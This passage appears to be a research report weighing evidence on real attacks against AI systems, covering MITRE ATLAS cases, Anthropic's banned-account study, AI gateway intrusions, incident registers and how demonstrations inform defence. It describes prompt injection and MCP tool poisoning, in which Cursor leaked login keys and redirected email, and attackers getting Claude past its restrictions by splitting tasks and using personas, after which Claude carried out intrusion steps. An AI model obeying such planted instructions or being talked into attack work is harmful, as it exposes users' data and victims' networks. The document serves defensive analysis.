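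The attack on Amazon Q, Amazon's AI coding assistant, got much closer to doing damage. On 13 July 2025, a GitHub user called lkmanka58 used an access token with excessive permissions to add code to Amazon Q's extension for the code editor VS Code. Amazon's release process automatically included the code in a version that went out to customers four days later. The code was supposed to start the assistant, let it use every tool without asking for permission, and tell it to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

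A syntax error prevented this. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) states that the planted code changed nothing on customers' systems. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), a vulnerability record republished by Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes it as inert and of medium severity. MITRE links to the planted code on GitHub, so anyone can look for the error without relying on Amazon's account, which makes this one of the best-supported incidents in ATLAS.

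MITRE also calls this a direct prompt injection. But the planted code would have launched Amazon Q with the attacker's own instructions, so the attacker did not have to trick it into obeying a stranger. Anyone who can run code on developers' computers can also delete their files with a few ordinary commands. The decisive weakness was the over-powerful token, which Amazon could have dealt with by narrowing its permissions and having a person review changes before release.

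### Phishing pages and "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"

The ATLAS entry on altered phishing pages comes from a study of whether criminals use the methods that academics write about. Much academic work on fooling models relies on gradients, which measure how a model's output would change if each part of the input, such as a single pixel, changed slightly. An algorithm can use gradients to find a very small alteration that makes the model misjudge an image.

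Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public register, and found no incident in which an attacker had done this. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector was in daily use. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages, and human experts had to decide. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers looked closely at a small subset of the others and found tricks that phishers had known for decades.

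The website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023) offers screenshots of 100 evasive phishing pages. MITRE ATLAS, which names Norton's research group as the reporter, describes pages where phishers had altered a brand's logo by hand. The altered logos got past the model that recognises brands, but other parts of the detector flagged the pages. Human experts had to settle uncertain cases, so "flagged" may sometimes mean only that the system referred the page to an expert.

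MITRE treats the pages as one incident with one unknown actor, although they probably came from many phishers. It also dates the incident to December 2022, five months after the month the researchers sampled.

Two further case studies in the paper help explain why phishers might not use gradients. Facebook's spam detector has several layers, which mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attackers who send many trial messages, and few messages reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. Spammers also get no immediate verdict to learn from. An algorithm that fools one model is of limited use because a spammer has to get past every layer.

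The other case study is a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few attempts, or queries, as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the team in third place needed 608. But the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution, and the winners were the last to do so. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal may well prefer the quicker method, even if it takes more queries.

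Apruzzese and colleagues looked at 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of the 88 that dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them, only three gave a cost in money, and none measured the human effort involved.

The paper's evidence is weaker than its title suggests. The phishing data cover one company's detector for one month, and only pages near the boundary between safe and phishing. A well-computed alteration might have led the detector to rate a page as clearly safe, which would have kept it out of the sample. A tiny computed change might also be invisible in a screenshot. The researchers seem well aware of such limits, since they wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" on their closing slide in answer to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

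Later work has not overturned the finding, but has not tested it much either. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on systems that detect intrusions from network traffic, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade one. It relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and others rather than a new search. It also argues that such attacks are unlikely in practice because outsiders can't see inside a company's intrusion detector or send it queries. The phishing study is still the best evidence in ATLAS about how criminals try to fool a classifier, and it suggests that they use simple manual tricks.

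### Malware that used AI services

On 10 July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency team, received reports of suspicious emails to government bodies. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the senders used compromised accounts and posed as ministry officials. The attached archive contained malware that CERT-UA named LAMEHUG. Security Affairs' *LameHug* says the program used Qwen 2.5 Coder, a Chinese language model, through the Hugging Face website to turn written descriptions of tasks into commands. SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software*, a Ukrainian government statement, says the malware gathered details of the infected computer and copied documents from the user's folders.

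Spies have long done this with commands written in advance, so the attackers could have done it without the model. MITRE suggests that freshly generated commands may be harder to detect, which is plausible. But using the model also created a new weakness, because LAMEHUG had to contact Hugging Face from inside a government network and would have lost its source of commands if Hugging Face had cut it off. The public accounts don't include the number of infected machines or stolen documents.

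CERT-UA linked the campaign to APT28 with moderate confidence. *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that CERT-UA did not explain why. MITRE's description says that the malware is "attributed to" APT28, but the actor field contains only the group's name, so anyone who uses only the data fields won't see the uncertainty.

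SesameOp has even less to do with AI. Microsoft (2025) found the malware while investigating spies who had been inside an unnamed organisation's network for months. To send commands to the infected machines without attracting attention, the intruders passed them through an OpenAI account. OpenAI let customers set up "assistants" (customised AI agents), each with a name and a description. The malware regularly read the list of assistants in the attackers' account. If a description contained the word "Payload", the malware fetched an encrypted message, ran the commands in it and posted the encrypted results as another message.

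The SesameOp attack did not involve a language model. Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the account and found only limited use of the API, and OpenAI disabled the account. The intruders could have used almost any online service that stores text, although traffic to OpenAI may look innocent in an office where everybody uses ChatGPT. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Assistants API Exploited in 'SesameOp' Backdoor* publicized the attack using facts from Microsoft's report.

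MITRE lists the OpenAI Assistants API as the target of SesameOp, but the intruders were spying on an unnamed organisation. An analyst who filters ATLAS by target would therefore count SesameOp as an attack on an AI service.

In a later exercise, Check Point researchers relayed commands through the public web versions of Grok and Microsoft Copilot, which can fetch web pages for users who have not logged in. OpenAI could stop SesameOp by closing an account, but the researchers' method used no account, which makes it more worrying in that respect.

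### A poisoned package and a tool for sale

Koi reported in September 2025 that a package called postmark-mcp was stealing users' email. The package let AI agents send messages through Postmark, a service that companies use to send email. An unknown person had published it while posing as Postmark. The first versions did only what they claimed to do. After downloads passed 1,000 a week, the publisher released a version that used very simple code to secretly copy every outgoing email to the publisher's own address.

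The same trick would have worked in a package for ordinary programs, since the attacker did not deceive any model. Companies can defend against it by checking who publishes a package and what each update changes. AI agents matter here mainly because they created demand for new connecting software, which people installed quickly with little checking. The number of victims is unknown because one company may download a package many times and some users may never have installed the bad version.

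There is no recorded attack to assess for ProKYC, the deepfake tool that Cato Networks found on sale. The tool creates a false identity document and a matching video of a face, so a buyer can open an account under an invented name. MITRE lists the sellers as the actor and identity-checking services as the target.

The iProov exercise, which MITRE added to ATLAS on the same day, is better evidence that the attack can work, because iProov's team got a face-swapped image past a mobile identity check. A bank that read both entries would have good reason to test its own face check, but it still would not know whether anyone had beaten that check with ProKYC.

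### How often the AI-specific step was decisive

| Case | Known effect | Support beyond the first reporter | AI-specific step decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Jacking | Use of models at victims' expense | A similar case reported by Microsoft | No |
| Storm-2139 | Prohibited images | A civil court case | Yes |
| Copying of Claude | Over 16 million exchanges, benefit to rivals unmeasured | Unnamed industry partners | Yes |
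| Skynet | None | A public malware sample | No, it failed |
| Amazon Q | None | The planted code is public | No |
| Altered phishing pages | Fooled one part of a detector | Public screenshots | Only against that part |
| LAMEHUG | Not published | Unclear | No |
| SesameOp | Months of spying | OpenAI found and closed the account | No |
| Postmark package | Copied users' emails | None in ATLAS | No |
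| ProKYC | No recorded attack | Unclear | It would be, for a buyer |

The AI-specific step was clearly decisive in only two of these ten cases. At least four of the other eight depended on ordinary weaknesses in software or its set-up: Clearview's exposed code repository, the PyTorch package, ShadowRay and the malicious models on Hugging Face, which ran hidden code when loaded.

The attackers did have to mislead a model in at least three other cases: Tay, the VirusTotal samples and the Chinese tax fraud. Several security vendors classified the altered files on VirusTotal as ransomware, although most of the files would not run. In the tax fraud, the attackers bought photographs of faces on a black market, used software to make the faces blink, and fed the video to the tax office's face check through a modified phone.

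ATLAS uses the label "Incident" for successful thefts, failed attempts, a program that may never have had a target, and a product advertisement. In most of the cases, companies would have blocked the attacker's main route if they had kept their credentials safe and checked the software they installed.

ATLAS cases may still understate the share of attacks that target models. Investigators have spent decades learning to find malware and stolen passwords, which leave traces in logs that most companies keep. A successful prompt injection may leave only an odd answer in a chat window. The ratio of two in ten therefore covers only the attacks that somebody noticed, and the true share could be much higher.

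### LAMEHUG and ATT&CK's page on APT28

MITRE's LAMEHUG entry links to the ATT&CK page on APT28, which makes it easy to compare how the two catalogues treat the same adversary.

ATLAS and ATT&CK differ most in their sources. For LAMEHUG, MITRE ATLAS cites CERT-UA's alert, a news article and a security company's analysis, and of the three publishers only CERT-UA is known to have received reports from the targets. ATT&CK's page on APT28 draws on many years of reports by competing security companies and by governments, including the US Justice Department's 2018 indictment of Russian intelligence officers. Most of that page would still be supported if one of those reports were wrong, whereas most of the ATLAS entry depends on CERT-UA having interpreted LAMEHUG correctly.

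Investigators have also had many chances to observe APT28. On 21 June 2025, less than four weeks before the LAMEHUG alert, CERT-UA published *Cyberattacks UAC-0001 (APT28) in relation to public authorities using BEARDSHELL and COVENANT* (2025), which describes attacks with different malware. A Ukrainian ministry can therefore expect APT28 to keep attacking public authorities. It has much less reason to expect the next attack to involve a language model, since the LAMEHUG entry records only one campaign that used one.

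The ATLAS entry does better on detail. It lists eight steps in order, from the compromised email account to the removal of files, and seven of them would fit in an ordinary ATT&CK record. A defender can search for an attachment called Appendix.pdf.zip, a program with the unusual extension .pif, a file called info.txt in a particular folder, or connections to Hugging Face from machines that don't need it. ATT&CK's group page for APT28 lists what the group has done across many operations, but not the order of events in any one of them. ATT&CK's campaign pages would be closer to an ATLAS case study.

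Some ATLAS incidents are less useful to a defender searching a network. MITRE's SesameOp entry lists a single step, the relay through OpenAI, and mentions the intruders' other methods only in its summary. A defender looking for the malware has to go to Microsoft, which published file names and a query that lists the programs on a network that contact OpenAI. At a company that uses OpenAI's products heavily, most of the results will be innocent, and an analyst will have to pick out the programs that have no reason to contact OpenAI.

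## Reports from AI providers, incident registers and surveys

Sources other than ATLAS also report attacks by real adversaries. AI companies report on customers they have banned, security firms report on break-ins at companies that run AI systems, and several registers collect published cases. Together these sources describe far more hostile activity than the 18 incidents in ATLAS, but most of it involves using AI to attack others, which is not evidence that anyone is planting instructions in the travel company's hotel reviews.

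### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators identified the accounts. The study covers only accounts with enough detail to map to ATT&CK, so it omits others that Anthropic banned in the same period.

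Anthropic's team summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques described in the summary and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics. The median account holder used Claude for 16 techniques.

| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
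| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or evading security tools | 54.9% |
| Moving through a victim's network | 6.5% |

Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers use AI mostly to prepare, and much less often once they are inside a network. That seems right for this sample, but the observations differ from ATT&CK's procedure examples. An account holder who asks Claude for a program to disable antivirus software may never run it against anyone, and Anthropic can often see only the request.

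Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points reflect the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 reflect how much the model could help through the product the user chose, and up to 30 reflect actual or potential consequences. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study to 56.1% in the second.

Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is making attackers more capable, though they grant that better detection may have contributed. They also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing. A rising share of risky accounts within a selected sample can't establish that, and they don't give the number of accounts in each half. The score also doesn't measure harm, since it counts potential consequences and relies on Claude's own grading of users' technical skill.

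GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for the attacker behind an espionage campaign that it disclosed in November 2025. GTG-1002 got the maximum score of 100, yet used only 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts. It differed from those accounts in having Claude carry out whole stages of the attack. Claude exploited a flaw in a public web server, collected keys from inside the network and used them to move through the victim's cloud systems. A human set the goals and directed the final removal of data. ATT&CK had no entry for an AI agent that chooses and links the steps, so a list of techniques made this campaign look much like a more ordinary one.

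Anthropic's records omit attackers it failed to notice and those who used a competitor's model or ran a free one on their own machines. The study counts each account as one actor, but one person may have held several accounts. The figure for moving through networks may be low because attackers preferred their existing tools, Claude refused to help, or the summaries left it out.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, covers misuse of both Google's Gemini and other companies' tools. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* that Chinese and North Korean hackers used AI to analyse stolen information, pose as recruiters and spread through networks.

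Anthropic released another collection of cases in September. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* lists the collection's seven subjects, which include cyber operations, fraud and surveillance. Of the seven, only illicit distillation is plainly an attack on AI, and Anthropic had already alleged it in February.

### AI techniques and campaigns in ATT&CK

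MITRE has also been adding attacks that use AI to ATT&CK. The AI techniques in version 20 followed several in version 19, released in April. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* describes one of these, in which an attacker asks a chatbot to help research a target's staff, technology or business partners. Another, MITRE's *Generate Content*, covers making text, images, audio or video for use in an attack, with or without AI.

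Evidence for the first technique is hard to get from a victim because, as MITRE's *Detection of Query Public AI Services* (2026) warns, much of the activity happens outside the target's view. AI providers are better placed to see it, so ATT&CK now depends partly on a kind of source that barely existed when MITRE designed the framework. Glexia, a security company that republishes the entry, lists two groups that have used the technique: Kimsuky, which Western governments link to North Korea, and APT42, which security firms link to Iran.

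Version 19 also has a campaign entry for GTG-1002, and both of the entry's references are to Anthropic's own account. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's listing of that version describes operations against about 30 organisations. The campaign received plenty of press coverage, some of it sceptical. The AI Incident Database's collection of articles on the case includes one reporting that researchers questioned Anthropic's claim of 90% autonomy.

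The Mexican government campaign, which MITRE added in version 20, has stronger public evidence. The Israeli company Gambit Security recovered material the attacker left behind. VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* summarises its findings. Gambit found that a single attacker used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, for everything from reconnaissance to analysing the stolen data, and took hundreds of millions of citizens' records.

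Anthropic could compare Gambit's records with its own. According to a press report quoted in Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, the company investigated the claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. This is good evidence that Claude was used, but the evidence for the size of the theft still comes mainly from Gambit. Reports also differ on the number of victims. ThaiCERT's March notice, *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* (2026), lists at least ten agencies, including a financial institution, while Gambit's full report in April lists nine government organisations. The only difference may be whether the financial institution is counted.

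Both campaigns were attacks with AI, but they also involved a small attack on AI. GTG-1002's operators used invented personas and split their work into harmless-looking tasks to get past Claude's restrictions. In the Mexican case, Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but later complied. These cases show that real adversaries manipulate models, but the model was one they were using themselves, to attack organisations that need not have had any AI. A company with a customer-service chatbot can't infer from this that strangers will try to turn the chatbot against its customers.

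### Break-ins at AI gateways

Evidence of attacks on companies' own AI systems has also grown, mostly through reports from security firms. Microsoft (2026) described three such break-ins in August. One involved LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from a company's applications to models run by other companies. A gateway has to store the keys those companies issue, which makes it attractive to attackers.

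| System | Purpose | Likely way in | What the intruders did |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Connects applications to AI models | Flaws in a gateway exposed to the internet | Stole keys and database records, installed a cryptocurrency miner |
| RAGFlow | Finds documents for a model to use in its answers | The exposed application, exact flaw unknown | Planted code to copy new model keys |
| Kestra | Runs automated workflows | A flaw that bypassed the login | Searched for secrets, installed a miner |

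In the LiteLLM case, the intruders probably combined two flaws. One let a logged-in user run commands on the server, and the other may have let the intruders skip the login. They read the gateway's settings from memory, found the password to its database and copied the model keys stored there. They also removed other criminals' mining software to make room for their own.

The RAGFlow intruders were more patient. They first had the server contact an outside address they had supplied, probably as a test, and got their own code running several days later. The code loaded whenever the application started and copied each new key as an administrator entered it.

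Nearly all of this was conventional intrusion. Flaws in web software, stolen keys and hidden miners were familiar long before companies ran language models, and Microsoft did not report in any of the three cases that the intruders had deceived or altered a model. Kestra is not specifically an AI product. By the test applied to the ATLAS incidents, no AI-specific step was decisive. But the intruders knew which LiteLLM tables held keys and which part of RAGFlow's code handled them, so someone had studied AI products.

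Microsoft's general claims go slightly beyond the evidence in its cases. It writes that attackers stole credentials, kept lasting access and made money from victims' machines across the cases, but it found no cryptocurrency miner at RAGFlow. It also noticed that some of the malicious code was unusually tidy, with explanatory comments and careful error handling, as code from a language model often is. It sensibly draws no conclusion about who or what wrote the code.

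SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the security company Darktrace found a LiteLLM gateway on Amazon's cloud mining cryptocurrency in June. SiliconANGLE described the abuse itself as "ordinary", although the gateway had access to Amazon's hosted AI models.

Wiz, a cloud security company, ran honeypots, which are decoy systems that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Over 90 days they drew sustained attacks on LiteLLM and other AI services. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists prompt injection, credential theft and cryptomining among the attacks. The prompt injection is more relevant to ATLAS's gap than the cryptomining because it involved outsiders trying to give instructions to somebody else's model. But a decoy has no customers or real data, so the attempts don't show what such an attack would achieve against a working company.

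### What the registers count

A defender who wants a total might turn to a register of incidents. Three of them differ a good deal in what they admit.

| Register | What it admits | How it grades evidence | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Reports from trusted contributors of real incidents in AI systems in use | No grades described at launch | Data shared among contributors |
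| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system | Optional fields, filled in unevenly | 1,366 incidents by March 2026 |
| AI Hacking Incidents | Published cyberattacks in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected | Confirmed, strong or suspected | 289 attacks by 17 November 2026 |

MITRE's incident register comes closest to providing what ATLAS lacks. Colter and colleagues write that MITRE opened it in September 2024 so that organisations could exchange anonymised accounts of incidents, including what the attacker did and how the victim noticed. They compare it to aviation schemes for sharing safety data. Confidentiality should encourage victims to contribute, but it also prevents outsiders from using the register to check how often attacks happen.

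The AI Incident Database has a much broader subject. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) gives examples that include a driverless car killing a pedestrian and a face-recognition error that contributed to a wrongful arrest, neither of which involved an attacker. The database has optional fields for details such as an attacker's intent, but contributors fill them in inconsistently, so a search for attacks will miss some. Its 1,366 incidents correspond to 5,499 reports, about four per incident, so a count of reports would mostly measure press interest.

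*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) covers only cyberattacks and is the most explicit about evidence. An entry is "confirmed" if the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attacker used AI and has evidence such as recovered prompts. It is "strong" if a credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces such as coding style. It is "suspected" if the evidence is thin or second-hand, which includes an attacker's own boast. The register had 146 confirmed entries, 110 strong and 33 suspected.

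These grades are more useful than ATLAS's single label for real incidents, but they measure confidence that the attacker used AI, not whether the attack worked. The register gives its top grade to a failed attack in 2024 that used a cloned voice to impersonate the head of the password company LastPass.

An entry can also be confirmed without a second source. Only 57 of the 289 attacks have two or more independent publishers, so at least 89 of the 146 confirmed attacks do not. An AI provider may well be right about its own customers, but readers will usually not find independent corroboration.

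The register is mainly about attacks with AI, yet it includes LLM Jacking and Storm-2139, which ATLAS also lists as incidents.

### Why the totals cannot be added

The simplest reason not to add up the counts from these sources is that they overlap. GTG-1002 appears in Anthropic's study, in ATT&CK and in the AI Incident Database, so a total would count it more than once. Anthropic's September collection covers December 2025 to August 2026, which overlaps by about four months with the study of banned accounts. Some of that study's results also appear in Verizon's yearly report on data breaches.

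The registers also count incidents differently. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor with summaries that it marks as AI-generated. OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026) records the study of 832 accounts as a single item. By contrast, *AI Hacking Incidents* has five entries for February 2024 about state-linked groups that used ChatGPT, one for each group. The same activity could therefore count as one incident, several or hundreds, depending on the register.

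Another item in the monitor mixes the two kinds of attack. OECD's *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Surge as Adversaries Exploit and Target AI Systems* (2026) treats a yearly report by the security firm CrowdStrike as one item. The summary covers both attackers who used AI to write tools and attackers who poisoned AI software. A count of such items therefore does not show how many companies had suffered an attack on a model.

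Even an accurate list without duplicates would not show how common attacks are, because none of these registers records how many AI systems were both exposed to attack and monitored. The total in *AI Hacking Incidents* rose from 80 attacks in 2025 to 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. Attackers probably used AI more, but investigators also looked harder for it and providers published more. The register carries a caution that its counts show what people noticed and wrote up.

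Its figures on autonomy are a little more robust. AI did at least part of the attack work itself in 13 of the 80 attacks in 2025 (16%) and 79 of the 177 in 2026 (45%). A general increase in reporting would not by itself raise this share, although growing interest in stories about autonomous hackers would.

Totals can also seem more authoritative than they are when researchers repeat them. Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis of 500 adversarial attacks in what they call a MITRE ATLAS dataset as evidence of the scale of attacks on AI. ATLAS has far fewer than 500 case studies, so the 500 attacks can't all be ATLAS incidents.

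### Surveys of practitioners

Asking companies directly avoids the bias of published reports, since a company may tell an interviewer what it would not announce publicly. When Microsoft launched the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, it cited a survey of 28 organisations, which Kumar and colleagues published in 2020 as *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. However, the survey's main finding concerns how prepared companies are for attacks, which does not establish whether such attacks have occurred.

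For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023), Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners about attacks that had occurred and threats that worried them. They found no characteristic of an organisation that predicted its exposure to threats.

Answers to such surveys depend heavily on how the questions are worded. A respondent asked about attacks on "your AI systems" might include a stolen cloud password, but one asked whether anyone has manipulated a model's inputs would not. Respondents can only report attacks they know about. Both surveys describe machine learning before companies widely gave language models access to email and customer records, so they are not a guide to the risk in 2026.

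### Three explanations for the few recorded attacks

Attacks on AI may be rare in the record because few occur, victims detect few of them, or few detected attacks become public. These explanations correspond to low values of N, d and p, respectively, in the earlier formula for intrusion reports.

The gateway cases give some support to the idea that few adversaries target the model itself. The RAGFlow intruders controlled a system that chooses documents for a model to read. They could presumably have changed the model's answers by planting false documents, but as far as Microsoft could tell, they only wanted keys. The LiteLLM intruders had a similar opportunity and installed a miner. If criminals with this access still prefer keys and computing power, manipulating a model's answers may not yet be very profitable.

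There is also evidence against this explanation. Wiz's decoys received prompt injections, and the alleged copying of Claude was extensive. Attacks on AI may be common where the reward is obvious, such as a leading model's abilities, and rare where the attacker would have to work out how to profit, as with a travel company's chatbot.

Poor detection is at least as plausible an explanation. Microsoft's evidence came largely from records of programs, files and network connections, which would rarely reveal a false document or a hostile sentence in a conversation. Even in the RAGFlow case, Microsoft could see that an intruder had run code but couldn't determine which flaw the intruder had exploited, because everything happened inside the application's own process.

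The companies that worked with MITRE in 2024 saw a need for better records. Colter and colleagues added logging of access to AI models to their list of protective measures, and note that Intel stressed its importance. This suggests, indirectly, that not everyone was already logging access, since there would otherwise be little reason to stress it. MITRE's warning that chatbot queries happen outside the victim's view concerns attackers who use AI for research. It does not apply to prompt injection, where the victim at least has the conversation on its own system.

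The claim that many attacks go unpublished is harder to assess. Krawczyk and colleagues state that many attacks on AI go unreported, but they offer no estimate. Victims have reasons to keep quiet, which is probably why MITRE built a confidential register. But security firms seem eager to write about attacks on AI when they find them. Darktrace, Microsoft and Wiz all published findings about AI gateways between July and September 2026. Silence is therefore a better explanation for the lack of reports about attacks that victims discover themselves than about attacks that would have shown up in a security firm's data.

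The shortage of incidents in ATLAS probably has different causes for different attacks. Firms detect and publicly report at least some break-ins at AI gateways. For prompt injection against ordinary companies, the public record is not enough to tell whether attacks are rare or poorly detected.

A company can make some progress on its own system by having experts read a random sample of conversations, much as Raff and colleagues proposed for other models. Suppose they read n conversations and find no attack, and that they would recognise a share s of any attacks in front of them. With 95% confidence, the share of conversations that contain an attack is then below about

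3 / (n × s)

If the travel company's experts read 3,000 conversations and would recognise half of all attacks, the limit is 0.2% of conversations. That would rule out attacks being common, but if the chatbot has a million conversations a year, nearly 2,000 of them could still be attacks.

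## Which defensive decisions demonstrations can support

A company that can't measure how often attackers target its AI systems still has to decide how to defend them. Demonstrations are often good enough evidence for fixing a design flaw or testing a system. They are weaker evidence for writing detection rules, and weaker still for dividing a budget among threats, because these decisions depend more on what real attackers do and how often they do it.

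### Fixing a design flaw

A developer deciding whether to repair a flaw needs to know that it exists, how much harm it could do and what the repair would cost. A good demonstration proves that the flaw exists and gives a fair idea of the possible harm.

In April 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs published a demonstration that ATLAS lists as case study AML.CS0054. It concerned the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI agents to outside tools such as email. Each tool comes with a written description of how to use it, which the agent's language model takes as input. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) explains that a tool's author can hide instructions to the model in that description, while the user typically sees only a simplified version. The firm called this tool poisoning and classed it as a kind of indirect prompt injection.

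Invariant's researchers ran two experiments on the coding assistant Cursor. In one, they connected it to a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions for the model to read the user's private login keys and a settings file, and to pass their contents along with the numbers. Cursor followed the instructions. It asked the user to approve the addition, but its approval window didn't show the full input.

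In the other experiment, the researchers also connected a trustworthy email tool. The description of the adding tool now contained a false rule about email, and Cursor sent every message to the attacker's address even when the user had named somebody else. The hostile tool only had to be connected for this to happen; the user didn't have to add any numbers.

This is enough reason to repair Cursor, even if no criminal has thought of the attack. The same was true of EchoLeak. The flaw is that the software trusts tool descriptions too much, so it doesn't depend on one customer's settings. The evidence is thinner for other products. Invariant named Anthropic, OpenAI and the automation company Zapier among those susceptible, but both of its published experiments used Cursor, and it gave no success rate. Other developers would have to test the attack on their own software.

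The demonstration is also weaker evidence about which repair to choose. Invariant recommended showing users each tool's full description, "pinning" each tool so that the software rejects a changed version, and restricting the flow of data between tools, for which it sells products. Showing the descriptions helps only if people read them, and pinning doesn't help if the tool was hostile from the start. A developer should therefore rerun the attack, with variations, after the repair.

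The frequency of attacks matters again when a repair is expensive, because a repair is worth making if it costs less than the attacks it would prevent. If a repair takes a programmer a few days and one successful attack could expose many users' login keys, it is worth making at almost any plausible frequency of attack. But Raff and colleagues put the extra computation for training a robust model at 100 to over 1,000 times the usual amount, and the model also loses accuracy. A demonstration alone cannot justify that unless a single attack would be disastrous. Repairs can also try users' patience. If an agent asks for approval before every action, people will probably start approving without looking.

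### Testing one's own system

A team that wants to test its own system mainly needs a description detailed enough to reproduce the attack. The team can then test directly whether the attack works on that system, without knowing whether criminals use it.

MITRE used exercises to test its detection rules when it developed ATT&CK. *Finding Cyber Threats with ATT&CK-Based Analytics* (Strom, Battaglia and colleagues, 2017) describes a series of "cyber games" between attacking and defending teams in MITRE's living lab, a live network of about 250 machines. MITRE chose a live network because its staff's ordinary activity made the attacks harder to spot, as it would in a real company. The attacking team imitated behaviour known largely from intrusion reports, but the evidence that the detection rules worked came from the exercises.

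MITRE is preparing similar rehearsals for AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter write that the first scenarios are prompt injections against organisations' chatbots. The supporting code is a set of playbooks for Ansible, a program that runs scripted tasks on other computers. A team can choose which language model to use. In May 2026 MITRE planned to release an initial version on the ATLAS GitHub pages and to write plugins for Caldera, its software for automating rehearsed attacks.

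The travel company could use such a playbook to plant its hostile hotel review in a test copy of the chatbot. The main benefit would come from repeating the test, because the company may change its language model several times a year, and a model that ignored the review's instructions in March could be replaced by one that follows them in June. An automated test takes very little effort to repeat.

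A successful attack is easier to interpret than a failed one, since a language model can respond differently to the same text. Suppose a hidden instruction works 2% of the time. A tester who tries it 50 times has a 36% chance of seeing no success at all:

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

The tester would need about 150 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate is below 2%. Even this would cover only one wording of the instruction in one type of conversation, and an attacker can try others.

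People who test conventional defences have the same difficulty. *Part 13* (2024), from the security firm SpecterOps' series on detection, points out that different tools can carry out the same behaviour in different ways, so a single test case is not enough to judge coverage. A published playbook may make this worse, because a developer could block its exact wording without fixing the underlying weakness.

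How often attackers use a technique does affect which tests to run if testing is expensive. Automated prompts are cheap enough that a team can try every demonstrated technique in ATLAS that applies to its system. But if the team hires a red team for three weeks, it has to choose which techniques to test, and it needs frequency data to do that, just as it would to divide a budget.

### Writing detections

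To write a useful detection rule, an analyst needs to know what traces an attack leaves, how those traces vary between attackers and how often innocent activity leaves the same ones. A demonstration can be an excellent way to learn what traces an attack leaves, because the analyst can match each of the researchers' steps to the logs.

However, a demonstration gives the analyst the traces of only one version of the attack. Researchers might plant instructions in plain English, while a criminal might write them in Portuguese or split them across three reviews. A rule that looks for the researchers' phrases would pass every test based on the demonstration but miss the criminal's instructions.

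The value of an alert also depends on how common the attack is. As an invented example, suppose the travel company's chatbot has a million conversations a year, and a rule flags 90% of attacks and 0.5% of innocent conversations. As long as attacks are rare, analysts would get about 5,000 false alarms a year, or 14 a day. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, the rule also produces 900 real alerts, so about 15% of all alerts are real. If only one in 100,000 is an attack, there are 9 real alerts among more than 5,000, and the analysts may well stop reading the alerts.

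The company can measure the false alarms by running the rule on its old conversations, if few of those were attacks, but it can't work out the number of real alerts from a demonstration. A sensible compromise would be to record matches without sending an alert and have somebody review a sample every week. This takes little effort if attacks are rare, and gives the company some evidence of its own if they are common.

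### How well ATT&CK guides detection

Incident reports should help with these problems because they show which behaviour real intruders rely on. But ATT&CK's record suggests that a catalogue built mainly on real intrusions doesn't automatically lead to good detection.

Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024), in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, studied the detection rules of three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, as of October 2022. ATT&CK's Enterprise matrix then contained 191 techniques, and each product had at least one rule for 48–55% of them. Without the rules that the products rated low or medium risk, coverage fell to 25–26%. Security teams are less likely to follow up alerts from those rules, so the higher figures made coverage look better than it was in practice.

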